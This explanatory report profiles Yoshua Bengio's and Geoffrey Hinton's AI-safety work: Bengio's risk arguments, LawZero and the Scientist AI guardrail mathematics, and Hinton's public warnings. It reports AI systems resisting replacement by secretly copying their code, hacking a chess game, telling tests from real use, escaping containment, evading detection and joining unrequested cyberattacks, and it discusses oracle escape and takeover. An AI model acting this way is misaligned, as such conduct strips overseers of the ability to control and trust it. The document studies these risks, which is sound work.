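Bengio took up neural networks in the 1980s because he thought a few simple principles might explain intelligence, much as a few laws explain physics. For most of his career, his results were so far from human abilities that he gave no thought to their misuse. When companies began using deep learning widely in the 2010s, he started to work on its social effects. He contributed to the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, and campaigned against discrimination by algorithms and against autonomous weapons.

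He set aside the larger danger for reasons he thought were still common among AI researchers in 2023. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and people would benefit greatly from AI before then. Human-level AI would also probably work quite differently from existing systems, so nobody could yet design safety measures for it. These reasons all depended on human-level AI being far off, but Bengio was trying to bring it closer. His main project was to give neural networks, which were mostly good at quick intuition, the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call "system 2".

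### What ChatGPT changed

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more struck by how well it worked. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4, the next model, reasoned noticeably better, and he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data.

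He also had a private reason for concern, because for more than two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks that might supply the missing reasoning. If scale alone had brought AI this far and his method might provide much of what remained, his old forecast was wrong. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, he wrote that his estimate of the time until superhuman AI had fallen from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. His August post gives the earlier estimate as decades to centuries, so that estimate may never have been precise, but the new range is the same in both.

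Geoffrey Hinton persuaded Bengio that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would quickly surpass human intelligence. Computers can make exact copies of what they have learned and share them over fast connections, whereas people speak at about 39 bits per second. Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That had also been true in 2019, but he now thought it might matter within a few years.

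Bengio wrote in the FAQ that he would really like someone to convince him not to worry, but talking to colleagues who thought things would be fine didn't reassure him. He was also thinking about his grandchild, then 20 months old. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion such as the wish to feel good about one's work, and that he needed another emotion, love for his children, to overcome it.

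Bengio has judged his earlier self more harshly over time. In 2023 he said he had believed the long forecast, though he admitted to "somehow looking the other way". By 2026 he told Wiblin that he had been hiding behind it. Wiblin objected that sceptics explain away people's worries the same way, by saying that the worried have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that each argument needs an answer on its merits. His explanation is good evidence about why he delayed, but it can't show that researchers who remain unworried are wrong.

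### Answering the sceptics

The FAQ tries to make the disagreement more precise by splitting the risk into four probabilities, all assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- *C*: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
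- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly *P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*))(1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if the two are independent. Bengio offered this as a poll for experts to fill in. Someone who put *A*, *B* and *C* at 50% each and *D* at 90% would get 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or just under 4%.

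Bengio suggested that reducing the number of people with access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost the same factor. That is true only if each user is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing one, a catastrophe is practically certain with a million users and still 63% likely with a thousand.

Over the next year he debated the subject repeatedly with Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Hinton and doesn't think today's AI poses catastrophic risks. In July 2024 he answered 13 objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. In most of his answers, he asks for very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about, because no one has a method that demonstrably controls even current advanced systems and the possible loss is enormous.

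One objection was that companies have every reason to build well-behaved AI. Bengio replied that engineers can give an AI system only an approximate safety rule, presumably in ordinary language. If the system can't easily reach its goal within the rule, it will search for a reading of the rule that lets it do so, as a company's lawyers search for loopholes in the law. This is Russell's point about incomplete objectives, applied to machines that take instructions in ordinary language.

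Other critics compared the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on a tiny probability. Bengio cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm from AI, which is not tiny. Nobody can check that estimate against past extinctions, and he accepted that it was not enough on its own to decide policy.

Some people had asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it drew attention away from harms that AI was already doing. He answered that nobody asks campaigners to stop working on climate change because child labour also needs attention, and that people worried about either kind of harm from AI want regulation. The complaint has persisted, and Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes a writer, Reisner, who faulted Bengio for discussing future deception by AI without mentioning the fake videos already affecting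 public debate. That is a fair criticism of the remarks Reisner heard, but the international assessments Bengio has chaired do cover fake content.

### From Mila to LawZero

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The other witnesses were Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he listed four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well it is aligned, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. He asked for faster regulation and a large increase in safety research. He also wanted highly secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defences against rogue AI. He compared the necessary investment to that made in the space programme. At the time he was still scientific director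 of Mila, the Montreal AI institute he had co-founded in the early 1990s.

His research changed direction that year too. He had always taken human intelligence as his model, including the ability to act on goals. Now he asked whether it was wise to imitate people, given their biases and capacity for deceit, and whether a machine could understand the world without pursuing goals. These questions led to Scientist AI, his proposal for a system that makes honest predictions, has no goals of its own and can check the actions of AI agents.

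Bengio stepped down as director of Mila in March 2025 to work more directly on AI risk (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*). He remained a professor at the Université de Montréal and kept an affiliation with Mila. On 3 June he launched LawZero, a 15-researcher nonprofit whose main task is to build Scientist AI. Its name refers to Isaac Asimov's zeroth law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm.

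In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that he was responding to evidence of deception and self-preservation in the latest models. In one experiment, a model that learned it was about to be replaced secretly copied its code to where the new version would run. In another, a model that was losing at chess hacked the computer to win. Booth pointed out that nearly all such cases came from contrived experiments that practically encouraged the AI to misbehave. They showed that models could behave this way, but gave little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

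Bengio made LawZero a nonprofit to protect its research from commercial and government pressure. According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems free from commercial influence*, he doubted that companies such as OpenAI would keep to their original missions. But OpenAI had itself begun as a nonprofit in 2015 and opened a for-profit arm four years later. When Booth raised this, Bengio said LawZero had the benefit of hindsight, and he wanted to avoid profit incentives and involve governments in running it.

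Involving governments is hard to reconcile with protection from government pressure, though any one government would find it harder to dominate if several were involved. Cost is the greater difficulty. Bengio's team can do early research with philanthropic money, but a full-scale Scientist AI would cost billions of dollars, and whoever provided the money would have a great deal of influence.

### The scientific assessor

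Bengio also chairs an international scientific report on advanced AI, a job that none of the other senior entrants has taken on to the same extent. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support the report in November 2023. His team produced *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between, including *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025).

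Britain started the project and, with Mila, supplies much of its administrative staff, but it agreed to leave the content to the scientists. A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. The report makes no policy recommendations.

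Bengio led 96 experts on the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). They concluded that general-purpose AI had improved rapidly and that companies were investing heavily in agents. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and openly disagreed about how serious some of them were. After the writing ended on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, which did far better than its predecessors on several of the hardest tests. Bengio added a note about these results and admitted that he had thought one of them was out of reach.

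The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only risks that arise from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Its central idea is an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence they may act too late. Bengio and colleagues found that:

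- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.
- Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Models increasingly told tests apart from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so developers might miss dangerous abilities.
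- Current systems were not capable enough to escape human control with no clear way of regaining it, but were improving in relevant skills.
- Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, though most such measures were still voluntary.

The report's finding on loss of control is less alarming than much of what Bengio says elsewhere, which suggests that he didn't use his role as chair to tilt the findings towards his public position. His senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also people who have criticised inflated claims about AI, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Officials can therefore use the report as a common account of the evidence without accepting Bengio's own views.

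The report's weaknesses are delay and limited political reach. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, estimated in July 2026 that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold in the year between editions. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had an official on the report's 2025 panel but declined to back the 2026 edition.

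*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 discussion in which policy specialists saw international forums converging on a similar list of AI risks. The specialists partly credited Bengio's report and the UN panel's. Since Bengio helps to lead both, the reports' agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two fully separate assessments would be. Governments can also agree about risks without agreeing to act on them.

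### Hope and alarm in 2026

In January 2026 Bengio said that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, when he had no idea how to fix the problem. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks*, reported that Bengio's optimism had since risen "by a big margin". He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, though he acknowledged that few others who focused on catastrophic risk shared this view.

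He told Wiblin in April that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work on Scientist AI. By his own account, he once believed what let him feel good about his research. His new hope also rests on his research, so it deserves the same suspicion until others have tested the mathematics and built the system.

Even if he is right, the mathematics covers only what an AI system might do of its own accord, not what people might do with an obedient system, such as seize power. Because Bengio now saw a way to avoid losing control of AI, he thought a dictatorship built with AI was probably the more likely catastrophe. He proposed a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. His most urgent request to AI companies was not to let AI systems they couldn't trust design the next generation.

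That summer, AI agents misbehaved outside contrived experiments. On 11 September, Bengio posted *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, in which he wrote that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Five days later, as employees resigned from AI companies and issued public warnings, he told AFP (2026) that "we're losing control". In October, his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), published by Transformer, urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs.

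This is consistent with his optimism in January, which was about whether a technical solution exists. He had never said that companies would adopt one in time, and he had told Wiblin that competition kept them focused on small changes to their existing methods. In November he was still warning, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that society wasn't ready for what was coming.

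## Scientist AI: Bengio's proposal and the objections to it

Bengio's optimism in January 2026 came from work on Scientist AI, a design that he and his colleagues had proposed in February 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that an AI system becomes dangerous in this way only if it combines intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. The leading companies are building agents that have all three. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities. Wiblin compared it to a weather model, which predicts rain without caring whether it rains.

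### Learning what is true instead of what people write

Bengio thinks that training a language model to continue human text can teach it to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that training it on people's ratings then rewards it for pleasing them. He wants to change both the data and the training objective.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program would mark each item in the new data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something somebody said. For example, it would record only that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record would be true even though the claim is false. Scientist AI would then separately estimate the probability that the claim is true, as one possible explanation of why somebody wrote it. The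 probability should be close to zero, because the claim fits badly with nearly all the other evidence. A user could ask Scientist AI directly about the shape of the Earth, whereas a language model gives the answer that some kind of person would give.

One of Scientist AI's two parts, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect and gives each one a weight. The weight is proportional to the theory's prior, or starting weight, multiplied by how well the theory fits the data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a simple theory gets more weight than a complicated one that fits equally well. Together, these weights are called the Bayesian posterior.

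The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. If the weights are right, its answers are calibrated, meaning events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Averaging also guards against overconfidence. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training may produce a model that relies only on the other, but the average still gives harm some probability.

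Bengio and colleagues split the system this way because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. DeepMind's Go program surpassed people by practising on games generated from the rules, and the inference machine could likewise practise on examples generated by the world model. But DeepMind's programmers already knew the rules of Go, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when the system must learn the rules itself.

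Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to help scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and eventually to help researchers build more capable AI safely. They plan to start by using it to check agents' actions.

### How cautious a guardrail should be

A guardrail is a check that blocks an agent's action if the predicted risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose Scientist AI has found three hypotheses about the patch:

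| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is sound | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| It has a minor fault | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| It lets attackers in | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, 0.05, or 5%. If the guardrail blocks anything riskier than 10%, the patch passes. The average is the right figure for anyone who trusts the weights, but only one hypothesis is true, and if the patch lets attackers in, the risk is 90%.

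In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper bound on the true risk. They began with independent observations of a process that never changes, and proved that after enough observations, the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm will predict at least as much harm as the true one. Here that is the attacker hypothesis, so the guardrail should assume a risk of 0.9. The proof doesn't give the number of observations needed. It also doesn't cover an agent's observations, which aren't independent because the agent's actions affect what it sees next.

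A more general result drops the assumption of independence. The designers choose δ, the chance they will accept that the bound ever fails. They also choose a cut-off α, which must be smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's prior. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

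true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the hypotheses kept

For the patch, the result depends on α:

| Cut-off α | Hypotheses kept | Risk the guardrail assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | All three | 0.9 |
| Above 0.05, up to about 0.26 | Sound, minor fault | 0.02 |
| Above about 0.26 | Sound | 0 |

Suppose each of the three hypotheses had a prior of one third. If the designers accept a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.017, and the guardrail has to use a risk value of 0.9. They could ignore the attacker hypothesis only by accepting a chance of failure above 15%.

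The bound becomes far more cautious when there are many hypotheses. Under the prior that Bengio proposes for Scientist AI, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen letters, starts with a weight below one in 10^30. To be sure of keeping such a theory if it is true, the guardrail must also keep a huge number of far-fetched theories, some of which will predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

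They tested the idea in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns, and each machine has ten yes-or-no features. The average payout depends on which features count, and the agent has to work out which ones do from 1,024 possibilities. If a payout exceeds a certain threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety.

Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very low α blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The game therefore gives no practical reason to prefer the bound to the average, though it is too simple to settle the question for real agents.

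The researchers also tried a guardrail that knew the true hypothesis. When it allowed a 10% risk on each turn, the agent still often died, because the guardrail limited the risk of each action, not the total risk. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

### The safety case of July 2026

A guardrail is useless if the system that estimates the risks is untrustworthy. On 2 July 2026, LawZero announced a formal safety case for Scientist AI's predictor in a press release titled *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. A safety case is a structured argument, with stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe.

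The main requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, is that training must never reward or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. The training data stay fixed, and engineers may not even choose between saved versions of the predictor based on how their forecasts turned out after release. Engineers may train the predictor on questions about consequences, such as whether an action would cause harm, and penalise wrong answers, but they may not penalise a correct answer because people acted on it and harm followed.

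Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor's published forecast shifts the odds of each step. A predictor that treats left and right alike can pull the marker towards a point on the right only if it pulls equally towards the matching point on the left, so it can't bring the marker from every starting point to one chosen off-centre point. It could still bring the marker to the centre, which is its own mirror image, so this symmetry doesn't protect against every outcome.

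The theorem is about the chance that training still produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify a harm and call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even behind a guardrail, would raise the probability of that harm by more than a set limit compared with giving no answers. They measure this increase using the ideal Bayesian posterior because nobody knows the true probabilities.

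They then group predictors into bands by loss, the training score for how far a predictor is from the posterior. The bands matter because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them. The useful comparison is therefore between dangerous and harmless predictors that are equally accurate. Two numbers describe it:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
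- *C* is the most by which training can multiply the share in any band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short, since the share in every band is at most *C* × *R* and so the overall share is too, but it is hard to show that *C* and *R* are small.

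The argument about *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where a particular harm occurs only if the guardrail misses the danger at 100 points in the chatbot's conversations with each of 100 users. If 1% of equally accurate predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

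But mistakes often have a common cause. If a predictor misunderstood how people become dependent on a chatbot, it could make all 10,000 mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't assume mistakes are independent, and agree that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would be dangerous. They argue only informally that such misunderstandings are rare.

They argue that *C* should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that leads towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if they share some feature that makes them easier for the training algorithm to find. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove that *R* is small.

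Even if both numbers are tiny, the theorem covers only harm caused by the predictor's own hidden tendencies. It does not cover:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- people who misuse an honest predictor or trick it with specially designed questions;
- agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting.

The argument also assumes that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would be good enough, but checking each answer separately could miss risk that builds up across many answers. If each answer multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.01 and the effects compound, 1,000 answers raise the odds from one in a million to about one in 50. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget, but leave the details to later work.

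They report no experiments. They specify what the program that labels the training data must achieve but don't provide such a program. *AI Safety* proposes combining the predictor with other checks that are at least partly independent of it, which seems wise because much of the safety case is unproved.

### Goals that arise by themselves

Researchers had worried about systems that only answer questions, which they call oracles, long before Bengio's proposal. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even an oracle in a perfectly sealed box affects the world through its answers, and a clever one might persuade people to let it out. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle's goal is to escape. One of its remedies is to restrict the oracle to a list of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. Bengio instead wants to train the system so that it never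 acquires such a goal.

An honest forecast can still change what it predicts. Suppose that forecasting a 5% chance of a bank run keeps customers calm, while forecasting a 90% chance leads them to withdraw their money. Both forecasts could then be accurate, so the system needs a way to choose between them. In Bengio's design, ordinary code around the predictor makes that choice and could, for example, pick the forecast that leads to less harm. The choice would still influence events, but people could inspect the code that makes it.

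A harder objection is that training might produce a network with its own goal even though nobody rewarded one. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and others described this possibility in 2019. Accurate prediction could itself become the goal, and a system with that goal would have a reason to make the world more predictable or gain computing power. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor gains nothing in training by influencing the world, because its data are fixed. They add that if a goal did arise by accident, the predictor could do serious harm only by getting many safety questions wrong in a coordinated way. Whether training would favour such a predictor depends on *C*, so this reply relies on the informal argument that *C* is small.

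A related problem is that a network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Paul Christiano and two colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. In Bengio's design, a component called the Explainer can break a prediction into a chain of statements in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns each one a probability. A false explanation should then contradict the predictor's other outputs, and training penalises such contradictions. Bengio and colleagues admit that this only partly solves the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

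### Theories that the search misses

Exact Bayesian inference is impossible on this scale. A system can fairly easily estimate how likely grass is to be wet if it is raining, but to estimate how likely it is to be raining if the grass is wet, the system must also consider snow, sprinklers and every other cause. Scientist AI would have to do this for theories about the whole world.

Bengio proposes training a neural network to approximate the calculation. The training objective has only one perfect solution, the posterior, so more computing power should bring the network closer to it. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with today's models, some of which became more deceptive as companies trained them with more computing power. But when they wrote in 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in specialised subjects.

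They compare the search for theories to a person with poor sight looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The person can make good guesses about where to look, but can't be sure they have found every mountain. This matters for safety because the guardrail can't account for a hypothesis the search missed. If Scientist AI had not considered the possibility that the patch lets attackers in, the worst risk on its list would have been 0.02 instead of 0.9, and the average about 0.005 instead of 0.05.

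As one remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose giving the system every theory that scientists have already put forward, but this wouldn't help with a danger nobody has thought of. Under the safety case, the system should also leave a margin for error and refuse to answer when it is too uncertain. That is sensible, but choosing the margin requires estimating how far the network is from the true posterior, which they leave to future work.

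### Saying what counts as harm

A guardrail needs a definition of harm, and Russell's argument about incomplete objectives applies to that definition too. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that theirs doesn't have to be that good, because only the guardrail uses it and the predictor never pursues it as a goal. People could also write the definition in ordinary language. Scientist AI would consider several interpretations, and the guardrail could block an action that is dangerous under even one plausible interpretation.

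The 2024 paper applies the same idea to cheating. One hypothesis might predict when harm happens, and another when somebody records it. Their predictions match until somebody tampers with the records, so earlier data can't distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues show that a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both hypotheses under consideration. If tampering counts as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

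These are good answers as long as nothing is searching for gaps in the definition. An agent that proposes thousands of actions until one passes is searching for such gaps, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. The actions that pass will tend to include those whose danger the guardrail has underestimated. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, when they asked how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator, but they left the question open.

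### Turning the predictor into an agent

Companies and their customers want AI systems that do things, so a safe system that only answers questions may lose out to unsafe agents. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that he should have better explained how his plan deals with this. In the short term, the predictor would work as a guardrail on other companies' agents. After that, he wants to build an agent from the predictor.

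The method uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A program can then choose actions by comparing these estimates. Bengio said that, with some changes to the training, the mathematics for the predictor could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The July safety case leaves agents to future work and warns that the guarantee no longer applies if engineers train the predictor on the results of its own actions.

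In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warned about a very similar arrangement, in which a user turns Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. The new version differs by adding a safety goal to each question. But the program would still be searching for actions that score well, so its safety would depend on the definition of harm holding up under the optimization pressure that Bengio and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

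Bengio also thinks that Scientist AI might be more capable than today's models, because it would learn what is true. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were promising. Bengio cited the pressure of competition, and said the companies also didn't really understand the method because he had not yet published the mathematics. That second reason has been weaker since July. A better test would be to build a Scientist AI and a language model with the same data and computing power and compare them. Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI could in principle match the language model's predictions, because labelling the data removes no information, but they have not shown this in practice.

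### Arriving in time

By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but a full-scale system would cost billions. Bengio expected to spend the next year or two on engineering, while the frontier labs' models kept improving. According to the 2025 proposal, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the labs or persuade them to build the guardrail themselves.

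When Wiblin asked what would happen if Scientist AI came too late, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him. He saw no better path and thought it would be irrational not to try. He also argued against putting all the money into monitoring current systems, which he called a game of cat and mouse that a smart enough AI would win. These arguments make a strong case for funding the research, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

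His plan also includes a version that engineers could build much sooner, a guardrail adapted from an existing language model. The July theorem doesn't cover this version. It applies to a predictor trained from the start on labelled data, because a language model may already have picked up the human drives that Bengio wants to avoid. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments with adapted models could show whether their method makes a model safer and better at reasoning. Until somebody builds the full system, such experiments are probably the best available test of the idea.

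## Geoffrey Hinton: warning the public instead of running a research programme

Geoffrey Hinton turned to AI safety in 2023 and resigned from Google in the last week of April that year, aged 75. He had worked on neural networks since he was a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, and part-time at Google since it bought his company in 2013. Since he resigned, his main public activity has been telling voters and politicians that AI may take control away from people. He had no plan like Scientist AI when he turned to safety, and he didn't assemble a team to look for one.

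### Why he left Google

On the day the news came out, Hinton denied that he had resigned in protest against Google, although his resignation is often described that way. In a tweet of 1 May, quoted by CNN, he wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly". *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he had also called Google a "proper steward" of the technology and expected it to be more careful than Microsoft. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he later said that he had left to "blow the whistle", but he was referring to what AI might become rather than accusing Google.

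Headlines at the time saying that he regretted his life's work were only partly right. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. More than two years later, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) quoted his estimate that AI might have come a week or two later without him, so he didn't feel very guilty. His plainest regret was the narrower one he gave in August 2025, when asked what he would have done differently. He said he wished he had thought about safety as well as about getting AI to work, according to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

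Hinton had already given the dangers some thought. In a 2021 graduation speech in Mumbai, he told students that autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), the transcript of a February hearing, records that Roger Grosse, a younger colleague at the University of Toronto, had encouraged Hinton to take an interest in safety several years earlier. So Hinton, like Bengio, had heard the case from someone he respected before he acted on it. By 2023 he no longer believed that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away.

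### What digital networks can do that brains cannot

Hinton's technical reason for changing his mind was that copies of a neural network can share what they learn. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections. In a November 2023 interview with The New Yorker, transcribed by the radio producer WNYC Studios under the title *Geoffrey Hinton*, he described 10,000 identical copies of one network, each studying different data. When one copy learns something, the others can apply its weight changes and gain the same knowledge without having seen the data. If each copy studied for one day, every copy would finish with 10,000 days of learning, or about 27 years, minus any overlap in what they had learned.

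People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. A list of the connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless to another. A teacher therefore has to put knowledge into words for a student to learn from, which is the slow channel Hinton had described to Bengio.

The argument assumes that networks learn something worth sharing, because chatbots that only rearranged common phrases would have only phrases to exchange with their copies. This is presumably why Hinton spent eight of his ten opening minutes before the Canadian senators explaining how language models understand text. He compared words to Lego blocks that have thousands of dimensions and can bend. The word "cat" has features such as having whiskers and being a pet, and the model adjusts the features of every word in a sentence until they all fit together. Hinton thinks people understand sentences in the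 same way, and he concluded that companies are creating "alien beings that really do understand". Senator Paulette Senior said she had followed about half of what he said.

Even a machine that learned faster than any person might not try to take over. To explain why it would, Hinton relies on Bostrom and Russell's older argument that a clever enough system will seek control because control helps with almost any goal. His own contribution was a reason to think such systems might arrive soon.

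He also responds to the common argument that a very intelligent machine would know what people meant. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But Hinton thinks this understanding makes people safer only if the machine's main goal is their well-being, and at present its main goal is the task.

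### From television to the Senate

In October 2023 Hinton told *60 Minutes* that AI systems would be very good at manipulating people because they would have read all the novels ever written and everything by Machiavelli. Fortune (2024) repeated this a year later, when he won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, including the Boltzmann machine, which borrowed techniques from statistical physics. The prize had nothing to do with his views on risk, but interviewers could now introduce him as a Nobel laureate.

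Hinton bases his case for warning the public on what happened with climate change. Energy companies, he argues, could get what they wanted from governments until the public understood that burning carbon was heating the planet, and politicians then came under pressure from the other side. He told the Canadian senators that technology companies now have the same influence over governments, and that he sees his role as educating the public until people push back.

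Hinton has taken his warnings to very different audiences. In November 2025 he discussed unemployment and regulation with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). The following summer he defended regulation in a conversation with a Republican legislator from Utah, in what Tech Policy Press (2026) described as a packed ballroom.

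On 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed US senators in private. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported that Bernie Sanders was inviting members of both parties to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so senators had a real incident to ask about. Hinton shared the hour with Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Afterwards he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. He also told the Atlantic that senators had responded well when he compared regulating AI to checking the safety of new drugs. This is his own impression, and nobody has published a record of the meeting.

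Hinton spoke at the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, but he left most of the time to Paul Christiano, who had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano lectured on three consecutive nights and began by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. If companies kept developing AI as fast as possible, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when nobody, including the American president, can stop them.

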